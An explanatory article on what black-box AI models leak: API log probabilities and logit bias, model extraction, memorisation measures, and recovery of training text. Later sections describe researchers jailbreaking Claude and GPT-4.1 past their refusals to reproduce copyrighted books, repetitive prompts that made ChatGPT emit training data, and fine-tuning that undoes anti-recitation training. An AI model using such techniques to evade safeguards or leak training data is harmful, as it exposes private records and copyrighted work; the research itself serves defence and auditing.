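# Sensitive information in large AI models, and how far black-box neural networks can be reverse-engineered

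## Black-box models and the kinds of information they hide

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. The best-known kind is the large language model, which is behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build the most capable language models mostly keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to customers, who send text and get text back. A model offered this way is called a black box because outsiders can query it (send one input and read the answer) but cannot see its internals.

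Black-box access protects the network's training data, which may include personal records, passwords or copyrighted books. It also protects the network's design, its weights and the abilities that its developer paid to give it. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) names intellectual property and privacy-sensitive training data as the usual reasons for hiding a model's internals, and adds that disclosure can make a model easier to attack. A large body of research, most of it less than ten years old, examines how much of this information an outsider can work out from the model's answers alone.

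### From weights to answers

A network that sorts images of handwritten digits, for example, takes a list of pixel brightnesses as input. Each unit in the first layer has its own weight for every pixel. It multiplies each brightness by the matching weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and the last layer produces ten scores, one per digit. The design and the weights determine the output for any input, so anyone who copies both has the model.

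Training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step. The training program feeds in a batch of examples with known answers, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It changes each weight slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. The program doesn't store the examples for later use, but some leave traces in the weights that are specific enough for someone to recover them, an effect researchers call memorisation.

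A language model applies the same machinery to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. In the main phase of training, the known answer is simply the token that comes next in the training text. In use, the model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula named softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the serving software draws the next token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token *i* as

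P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the token's logit, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the less likely tokens come up.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At a temperature of 0.5, the same logits give 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches 1.

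Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would have produced the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Someone who sees all the probabilities at temperature 1 therefore knows the logits up to a single unknown constant added to all of them. Providers that reveal scores usually report log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. In the example these are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, which are spaced 1 apart like the original logits.

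### What comes back from a query

Outsiders use a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which defines a fixed set of requests that a customer's program may send to the provider's servers and the fields that come back. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this business as machine learning as a service, typically with a charge for each query. The provider chooses which fields to return, and that choice strongly affects what information leaks.

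The most permissive level of access returns a probability for every possible answer. A ranked list gives the answers in order without their probabilities. Label-only access returns just the chosen answer. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls attacks that need only labels decision-based and those that use scores score-based. Text-only access is the language-model equivalent of label-only access. The customer sees only the chosen tokens, each picked partly at random unless the temperature is zero.

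Logistic regression, a much simpler relative of the neural network, illustrates how useful a score can be to an outsider. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. An outsider who sees the probability can reverse the conversion to get one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant, so 21 suitable queries are enough to recover a model with 20 inputs. According to Zhao and colleagues, extraction usually takes one to four queries per parameter. If the same model answers only "yes" or "no", each query shows only which side of a boundary the input falls on, and the outsider has to locate the boundary by trial and error.

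Deep networks can't be recovered with such simple algebra, but more detailed outputs still reveal more about them. Oh and colleagues predicted design details of small digit classifiers from 100 outputs each. Their average accuracy was 73.4% with full probabilities, 69.7% with rankings and 39.5% with labels alone, compared with 34.9% for guessing.

For language models, Chauvin and colleagues measured how much log probabilities help in a different task, detecting whether a provider has quietly changed its model. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities from two sets of ten such queries. On altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, the test scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. An established method that compares longer text answers scored 0.670. At the prices the researchers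 used, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $146 with text. These results show that a few decimals carry much more information than a word, but they don't directly measure how easily a model can be stolen, because detecting a change is far easier than finding out what changed.

The returned log probabilities are also noisy. Those from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fluctuated over two weeks for an identical query, because providers process requests in shared batches and spread them over different hardware. An outsider who needs precise values has to repeat the query and average the results.

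Commercial language models rarely return the full list of token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's and Google's documentation gives the same upper limit of 20. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini returned log probabilities in version 2.5 Pro but stopped doing so from 3.0 Pro onward, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them.

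An API may also let customers change the scores. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, describes a "logit bias" in its API reference. The customer assigns a token a number between −100 and 100, and the server adds that number to the token's logit before sampling. A large positive bias can give an unlikely token the highest score, and outsiders can use this to measure scores that the provider did not mean to show. Microsoft lists both logit bias and log probabilities as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models.

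An outsider with text-only access can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same query many times and counting how often the token appears. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) mentions this as a less efficient fallback for researchers who study closed models. A thousand repetitions would estimate the 0.665 in the worked example to within about three percentage points. But a token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million queries, so counting is impractical for all but the likely tokens.

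### White-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access, by contrast, as full access to the system, including the weights, the values that pass between layers, the gradients (the directions of change that training uses) and the ability to train the model further. The literature disagrees on what counts as "grey-box" access, which falls between the two. The same paper counts access to sampling probabilities as grey-box. NIST still treats a model that returns confidence scores as a black box, and reserves "gray" for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights. NIST's usage is more convenient here, so a model counts as a black box as long as outsiders can only query it, however detailed its answers are.

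Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, anyone who has a copy can compute every logit for any input, inspect every layer and retrain the model. They can also read the model's design from the file instead of inferring it from answers. The provider can no longer count or refuse queries to that copy, or notice suspicious patterns in them.

The training data may remain hidden even then. NIST includes training data in its definition of white-box knowledge, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically covers the weights, training procedure and source code without the data. Many openly released models fit that description, so an outsider who wants a particular training record has to extract it from the weights.

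### Four targets

Zhao and colleagues list four goals for an attacker: replicating a model's functionality, recovering its exact parameters, inferring its architecture, and reconstructing its training data. The table follows that list but broadens architecture to what Oh and colleagues call model attributes. These are facts about a network's design or training, such as its layer types, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusted the weights), or the dataset it learned from.

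| What the outsider wants | Who is harmed if it gets out | Name of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The people whom the records describe; owners of copyrighted or confidential text | Data extraction, when the aim is the content; membership inference, when the aim is to judge whether a given record was there |
| Model attributes | The developer, whose design is a trade secret; users, if the knowledge makes the model easier to attack | Attribute prediction |
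| Weights | The developer, who loses the model itself | Parameter recovery |
| Behaviour | The developer, whose rival gets the ability without the full cost | Distillation without permission |

Recovering a model's weights and copying its behaviour are separate goals because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes the stored weights but not the model's answers. Parameter recovery therefore aims to find the weights only up to such rearrangements. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, has a weaker goal. The copy may have a different design, and its maker judges it by how often its answers match the original's.

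The two also differ in difficulty. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) say that recovering all the parameters of a model with billions of weights is impractical, but that parts of a model can leak.

The literature uses "extraction" inconsistently. In the survey on language models by Zhao and colleagues, "model extraction" covers copying a model's functionality, recovering its training data and stealing its prompts. They include training data because it is the source of what the model learned, so they see recovering it as a way of extracting the model. NIST distinguishes "training data extraction", an attack on data privacy, from "model extraction", an attack on the model's privacy. A successful extraction in the wider literature may therefore yield somebody's home address or a matrix of weights. Here, "extraction"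 alone means extracting data, and attempts on the model go by the other names in the table. "Attribute inference" can also confuse readers, because NIST uses it to mean guessing a sensitive fact about a person in the training records, not inferring the attributes of a model.

### Information that never entered the weights

A chatbot's answer also depends on text the model receives when it is used. The company that runs the service usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Its software may also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes a model's internals (its weights, training data and training configuration) from the "deployment surface" (prompts, document stores and logs). A business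 that rents a model typically has access to the deployment surface but not the internals.

Text supplied at run time, such as a system prompt, can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Chauvin and colleagues recount that three times in 2025, users of the platform X encountered a version of the chatbot Grok running on a modified system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

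Such text leaks in its own ways. A system prompt sits word for word in the model's input, and a user may induce the model to repeat it or may reconstruct it from the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues put these attacks in a separate category. They rate measures that secure training data as highly effective against data extraction but minimally useful against prompt theft, and they rate prompt protection the opposite way. These ratings are summary judgements, not measurements, but the way the information is stored supports them. An operator can delete a document from the search collection immediately, whereas a record in the weights stays until someone retrains or edits the model.

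It is hard for an outsider to tell whether leaked information came from a model's input or its training data. If a company's chatbot prints a customer's telephone number, the number may have come from a retrieved file, from earlier in the conversation or from the training data, and the answer looks the same in each case. The operator can check the logs to see whether the number was in the input. Someone with only black-box access cannot see the logs, so they need other evidence before concluding that the model memorised the number.

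## Memorisation of training data

Models are trained to generalise, meaning they should predict well on text outside their training set. Retaining one person's social security number does not help with this, but a network can still do it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a single sentence containing such a number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 weights to predict the next character. When they typed the start of the sentence, including the first few digits, the network completed the number.

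The network was too small to store the news articles word for word. The researchers also stopped training when its error on unseen text was lowest, so they had not trained it for too long.

### What counts as memorised

Some definitions of memorisation depend on what a model can output. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows some *k*-token passage in the training data and the model, given that passage, reproduces the string exactly under greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at every step). For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable.

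Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare what happens with and without the example. The counterfactual memorisation of a training example *x* is

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S′), x), where S′ does not]

Here A is the training procedure, S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, M measures performance on *x*, and E is an average over subsets and the randomness of training. Zhang and colleagues let M be the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly from the preceding tokens. If models trained with a document get 80% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 30%, the document scores 0.5.

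Comparing two models whose training data differ by a single document doesn't work well, because random variation between training runs hides the document's effect. The researchers instead trained 400 models of about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of some 2.1 million documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document and about 300 did not, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document. In a collection of news pages, an announcement in all capitals scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Stock-option notices produced from a template scored below 0.04. Some badly garbled texts also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them could not predict them.

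Repetition has opposite effects under the two definitions. The more often a passage occurs in the training data, the more likely a model is to print it. But among the roughly 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the counterfactual score. Removing one copy makes little difference when the others remain.

Counterfactual scores are the better evidence that a particular record left a trace, but they require access to the data and hundreds of training runs. Outsiders therefore can't compute them, and they are impractical for the largest models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) keeps the counterfactual definition as a reference point and proposes a measure that needs less computation.

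### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a classifier, a model that assigns labels to inputs, sometimes has to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible. Images labelled "bird", for example, fall into many subpopulations, such as different species seen from different angles. A few of these are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. A training set will therefore contain many subpopulations that appear exactly once.

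He next assumes that a learner cannot reliably label a rare subpopulation until it has an example, and that fitting this example improves its predictions on similar cases. The frequency of each subpopulation is also unknown in advance. A singleton (the only example of its kind in the training set) may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/*n* of the data, in which case similar images will probably turn up later, or it may be an outlier so rare that nothing like it will appear again. One example is not enough to tell which. A learner that doesn't fit singletons therefore loses accuracy on the moderately rare subpopulations, and it can avoid that loss only by fitting the outliers too.

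Feldman turns this into a lower bound on the error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons not fitted

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are taken over the frequencies that the learner considers possible before seeing the data. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared once. This is the share of future cases that a learner puts at risk by failing to fit one singleton.

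In a dataset of 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*, about 8,500 examples (17%) are singletons, meaning each is the only example from its subpopulation. The expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once, τ₁, is about 0.47/50,000. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses on the singletons gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 8,500 × 0.9 × 0.47/50,000, or about 7 percentage points, to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

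The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If no subpopulations have frequencies near 1/*n*, the singletons are nearly all outliers, and ignoring them barely increases error. A learner that knew the true frequencies could also safely skip the outliers. If the labels follow a simple rule, the learner can fit a singleton without memorising it, by inferring its label from the other data. Wrong labels further weaken the case for memorisation. Fitting a doubtful label still helps if it is more likely to be right than any alternative, but the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising errors can reduce accuracy when there are many.

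Some direct evidence supports the argument. Feldman reports that in later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. They also found pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one from the training set and one from the test set, where the model's success on the test image depended on having trained on the other. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

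The theorem doesn't show that a language model must retain a social security number, because it concerns labels rather than word-for-word text, and because a random number doesn't improve any other prediction. Other theorists have shown that some learning tasks require a model to retain information about whole examples, but according to the 2025 survey, it is unclear whether such results apply to typical datasets. A more plausible link between the theorem and memorised secrets is that the training procedure can't distinguish useful rare examples from useless ones. *SoK* (2023), an overview of the field, makes this point about mislabelled examples, which are statistically indistinguishable during training from good examples of rare groups. A procedure tuned to fit rare examples would then retain some secrets as a side effect.

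### Canaries and exposure

Carlini and colleagues measure this side effect by planting canaries, which are random secrets in a fixed format, in the training data. One of theirs was "The random number is 281265017". Because the digits are random, anything the model retains about them is unintended. After training, the researchers compute the probability that the model gives to the planted sentence and to the same sentence with every other possible number. The canary's rank is its position in the list when the most probable sentence comes first, and its exposure is

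exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

A six-digit canary has a million possible values, so at rank 1 its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 19.9 − 10.0, or about 10 bits. At rank 500,000, the average for an unmemorised number, it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone with the ranked list needs. At rank 1,000 they find the secret on the thousandth guess, whereas random guessing would take about half a million guesses.

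A high exposure doesn't mean that the model will print the secret. The nine-digit canary above had rank 1 and was about 15 times as probable as the next candidate, but the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. For this reason *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants secret codes in data for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), measures recovery separately from exposure. Exposure values also depend on the number of candidates. A four-digit PIN can't score above 13.3 bits, even if the model reproduces it every time.

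How readily a model memorises a canary depends heavily on the amount of other training data. In a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences, a canary planted once became 1,000 times as likely as chance, and one planted four times reached the maximum exposure. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests endings for sentences in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences. The researchers had to plant a canary in its training data 10,000 times to reach an exposure of 10, and they detected no memorisation of very rare canaries.

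Carlini and colleagues also tracked a canary's exposure during training. It jumped after each batch that contained the canary and generally fell during the batches that didn't. In a related experiment, exposure peaked after ten passes through the data, when the error on unseen text was lowest. Stopping training at that point would therefore not have prevented memorisation.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

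Canaries are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues used ordinary training text in their scaling study. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open language models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. To find out whether the larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. These percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated passages. The researchers estimate that the largest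 model memorised at least 1% of the whole training set.

Extractability also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of repetitions. Only a small share of the passages that occurred just a few times were extractable. Prompt length had a similar effect. The largest model completed 33% of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. A tester who uses short prompts will therefore miss much of what a model has memorised, and an outsider who doesn't have the preceding text is at a disadvantage.

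Later work mostly supports these trends on newer models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on passages from books. The smallest needed about 64 repetitions before it reproduced substantial stretches word for word, and the larger ones needed fewer. *Shared Path* (2025) finds that longer prompts generally reveal more memorisation in multilingual models too. Larger models usually memorised more, but the largest MT5 model memorised less than the second largest, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model memorises when designs and training methods differ.

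### How much a model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information a model can store in total. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704 bits. Because the sequences are random, a model can't predict them by learning general patterns.

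The probability a model gives a sequence determines how many bits someone needs to write it down with the model's help. If the model gives a 704-bit sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, they need 100 bits, and the model supplies the other 604. The researchers added up the bits the model supplied across the whole dataset. As they enlarged the dataset, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, which is enough for roughly 36,000 of the sequences. Storing each weight with twice as many bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

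Real text has patterns, so the researchers had to subtract what a model gains by generalising from them. They compared the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data, and counted only the bits that the trained model saved beyond the reference. Models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, they relied more on shared patterns and memorised less about each passage. On the largest datasets, from which the researchers had removed duplicates, the models completed training passages about as often as unseen ones, so a correct completion there was not evidence of memorisation.

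The figure of 3.6 bits depends on training time, the form of the data and the method of counting. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) obtained 0.78 to 0.83 bits when models had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per weight for one adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model.

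Even at the higher estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, a modern model can store very little per training token. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. It could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. This extrapolates from models with at most 20 million weights, but it suggests that a large model stores almost nothing specific to the average passage. The passages it can reproduce word for word must take up far more than their share of the capacity.

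### Models that fill in blanks

All these results on text come from models that write one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model of each kind, both with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data, then trained both for one more pass on a collection of Enron emails. For 3,000 passages containing an email address, they gave each model the 100 tokens before the address and estimated the chance that it would complete the address exactly.

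An address counted as memorised if 10,000 attempts had at least a 50% chance of recovering it. This criterion is generous, since a success rate of about 1 in 14,000 per attempt meets it. The conventional model had memorised 213 addresses. The diffusion model had memorised 16 when it filled in one token per step and none when it filled in the whole address at once.

More steps help because the model can use the tokens it has already restored to predict the rest. When it fills several blanks in the same step, it has to predict each without the others. Luo and colleagues prove that if the blanks are filled in a fixed order, and extra correct context never makes the right tokens less likely, splitting the steps more finely never lowers the chance of exact recovery. The same effect appeared on a larger scale in a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, which recovered 179 addresses with more steps,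 up from 9.

The comparison may somewhat understate how much diffusion models memorise. It tests whether a model can complete a passage from its beginning, which is what conventional models are trained to do. Diffusion models are trained to fill in randomly chosen blanks, so some of what they retain might come out only with a different pattern of blanks.

### Hard cases

A famous quotation may appear in thousands of training documents. A model that completes it from the opening words has memorised it in the extraction sense, but the counterfactual score of any single document will be close to zero, because the model would have learned the same words from the other copies. A copyright owner has reason to care about extraction, but the counterfactual score is more informative about whether one private document affected the model.

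A phone number that occurs once usually presents the reverse problem, because greedy decoding will probably miss it even if training made it much more probable. Suppose a seven-digit number ranks 1,000th among ten million candidates. Its exposure is 13.3 bits, so the model's ranking greatly narrows the search even if the model never outputs the number. Counterfactual memorisation can also miss it if M counts only correct top choices, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Using the number's log probability for M would reveal the increase.

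Other strings are extractable even though the model could have worked them out without memorising them. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text containing the value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can do the arithmetic would produce the same digits without having seen that text, so both the counterfactual score and the count of unintended bits should be near zero. The same applies to a work email address that follows from a person's name and the employer's usual format. A model that outputs the address may still harm the person, but the output doesn't show that the address was in the training data.

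Finally, the prompt may already contain the answer. A model told to repeat "cat" 1,000 times will do so whether or not its training data contained such a passage, and a definition that allows any prompt would count the output as memorised. The scaling study excludes most of these cases by requiring the prompt to be the text that came before the string in the training data. Some cases remain, because an email may contain the same address in its header and its signature. Luo and colleagues therefore discarded prompts that contained any other email address.

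## Recovering training text from language models

A model can memorise a passage and still not reproduce it when prompted. To test this, researchers usually take 100 consecutive tokens from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this split as the common setting. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for claiming extraction.

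In its original form the test uses greedy decoding, so each prompt has one fixed answer and the model either passes or fails. Chatbots usually pick their tokens partly at random, which means that a prompt can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Jamie Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed a probabilistic version, which Luo and colleagues used for their count of memorised email addresses. If a single try succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

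1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

because (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that every try fails. When q is 1%, it takes 69 tries to have an even chance of recovering the passage, 230 tries for a 90% chance and 459 for 99%.

Anyone with the weights can compute q directly by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 target tokens, each calculated with the correct tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, q is only about 0.5%, although greedy decoding would recover the passage on the first try. Conversely, suppose a model is almost certain of 49 tokens but at one point gives a wrong token a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4. Greedy decoding then fails every time, while five random tries recover the passage in 92% of cases.

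### When a match counts as extraction

A match is weak evidence of memorisation if the model would have produced the same words without training on them, as when the prompt already contains them. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told a version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with published training data, to repeat passages. It copied passages from outside its training data as often as passages from within it. They also examined a method that counts a quotation as memorised if it finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce the quotation. With Llama 2 13B, the method worked on a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It worked just as well on a remark that a basketball player made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended.

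Their remedy is to run the identical procedure on control passages, which resemble the ones under test but which the model can't have memorised. Each passage gets a score, normally the probability that the model generates it. For a passage under test, the researchers compute

p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

where N is the number of controls and k is the number that score at least as high as the passage. With 999 controls, a passage that beats them all has a p of 0.001. If researchers claim memorisation only at that level, a passage the model never saw will produce a false claim at most once in 1,000 times, provided that the controls really are comparable. The guarantee applies to one passage at a time. Someone who tests 100,000 unseen passages should still expect up to 100 false claims.

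Short targets often fail this comparison. When OLMo 2 32B had to produce only 10 tokens of Wikipedia text, it correctly completed 7.5% of training passages and about 1.8% of controls. Prediction alone therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions.

Sampling can miss memorized text when the target is long. For 50-token continuations from books, comparison with similar unseen books put the probability threshold for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would exceed that threshold, which is good evidence that the weights hold information about it, but nobody could sample for long enough to see it. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage "extractable" only if it passes the comparison and would also almost certainly appear within a realistic number of queries.

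### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues became the first to show that training text could be recovered from a large language model, using OpenAI's early model GPT-2. According to Luo and colleagues, Carlini's team recovered hundreds of word-for-word training sequences, some of them rare or sensitive, with only black-box access.

ChatGPT was harder to test because developers train chatbots to answer their users. A chatbot given 50 tokens of an article seldom continues it, so the standard test mostly fails even when the model has memorised the article. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found that a repetitive prompt could make ChatGPT 3.5 output training text, even though the prompt was unrelated to any of that text. The longest extracted string was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed,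 Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI had not published ChatGPT's training data, so Nasr and colleagues counted an output as training text only if at least 50 tokens of it matched a collection of text that the model had probably trained on. This rule excludes nearly all chance matches, but it also excludes any private record that ChatGPT printed if the collection didn't contain it.

### Whole books from commercial chatbots

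Nasr's team recovered fragments, but in 2025 Cooper and a different group of colleagues regenerated nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from a short prompt. Llama is an open model, so the researchers could control exactly how it chose its tokens, and they used a version without chatbot training. Ahmed and colleagues asked whether the same was possible with commercial chatbots, whose providers add safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text.

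Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, researchers tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 through the companies' APIs, which gave them only text. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If the answer roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of its text. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers jailbroke them with prompts built to get around a model's refusals. GPT-4.1 usually took 10 to 1,000 times as many attempts as Claude.

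The researchers scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in long, nearly exact passages. A program first finds runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards any resulting passage shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards any shorter than 100 words. Recall is the number of matching words in the passages that remain, divided by the number of words in the book.

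This measure is deliberately strict. If a model reproduced a 1,000-word chapter as ten exact runs of 50 words, each followed by 50 words of its own, the chapter would score zero. Text reproduced in the wrong order may not count either.

The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows. The costs cover the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Jailbroken? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage | Cost |
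|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the models on these numbers, because each figure comes from a single run, the settings differed between models, and the researchers had chosen the settings that recovered the most text. A low score can also reflect a refusal rather than a lack of memorisation. The GPT-4.1 run stopped when the model refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more text when they started afresh from the opening of each chapter.

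Most of the other experiments had recall of 10% or less. The main exceptions were also from Claude, which produced more than 94% of Orwell's *1984* and of two public-domain books, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Extraction of *The Duchess War*, one of the eleven in-copyright books, failed at the first step on all four models. To check that the models weren't simply guessing, the researchers also tested a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and extraction failed at the same step.

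Most of the books were chosen because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, so the study shows how much text can leak in bad cases but does not estimate how much would leak from an average book. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, and Grok 3's 1.3% of the much longer *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700.

The researchers informed the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

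### What fine-tuning brings back

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and fine-tuning can undo part of the training that stops a chatbot from reciting its training text. Cooper recounts that Javier Rando, working with Nasr and others, fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that the model had learned before the fine-tuning.

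Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, applied the idea to books. They cut novels and non-fiction into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each one, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into full text. They gave the models summaries of excerpts from 81 books that were not in the fine-tuning data and collected 100 outputs per excerpt. Any text the models reproduced from those books that was not in the summaries had to come from earlier training.

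Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched a test book for more than 26 words in a row, but afterwards some matches exceeded 460 words. The books used for fine-tuning didn't have to be by the same author as the test book. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back text by more than 30 other writers, and training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on machine-written stories had very little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on text the model had already seen reactivates what it stored in its original training.

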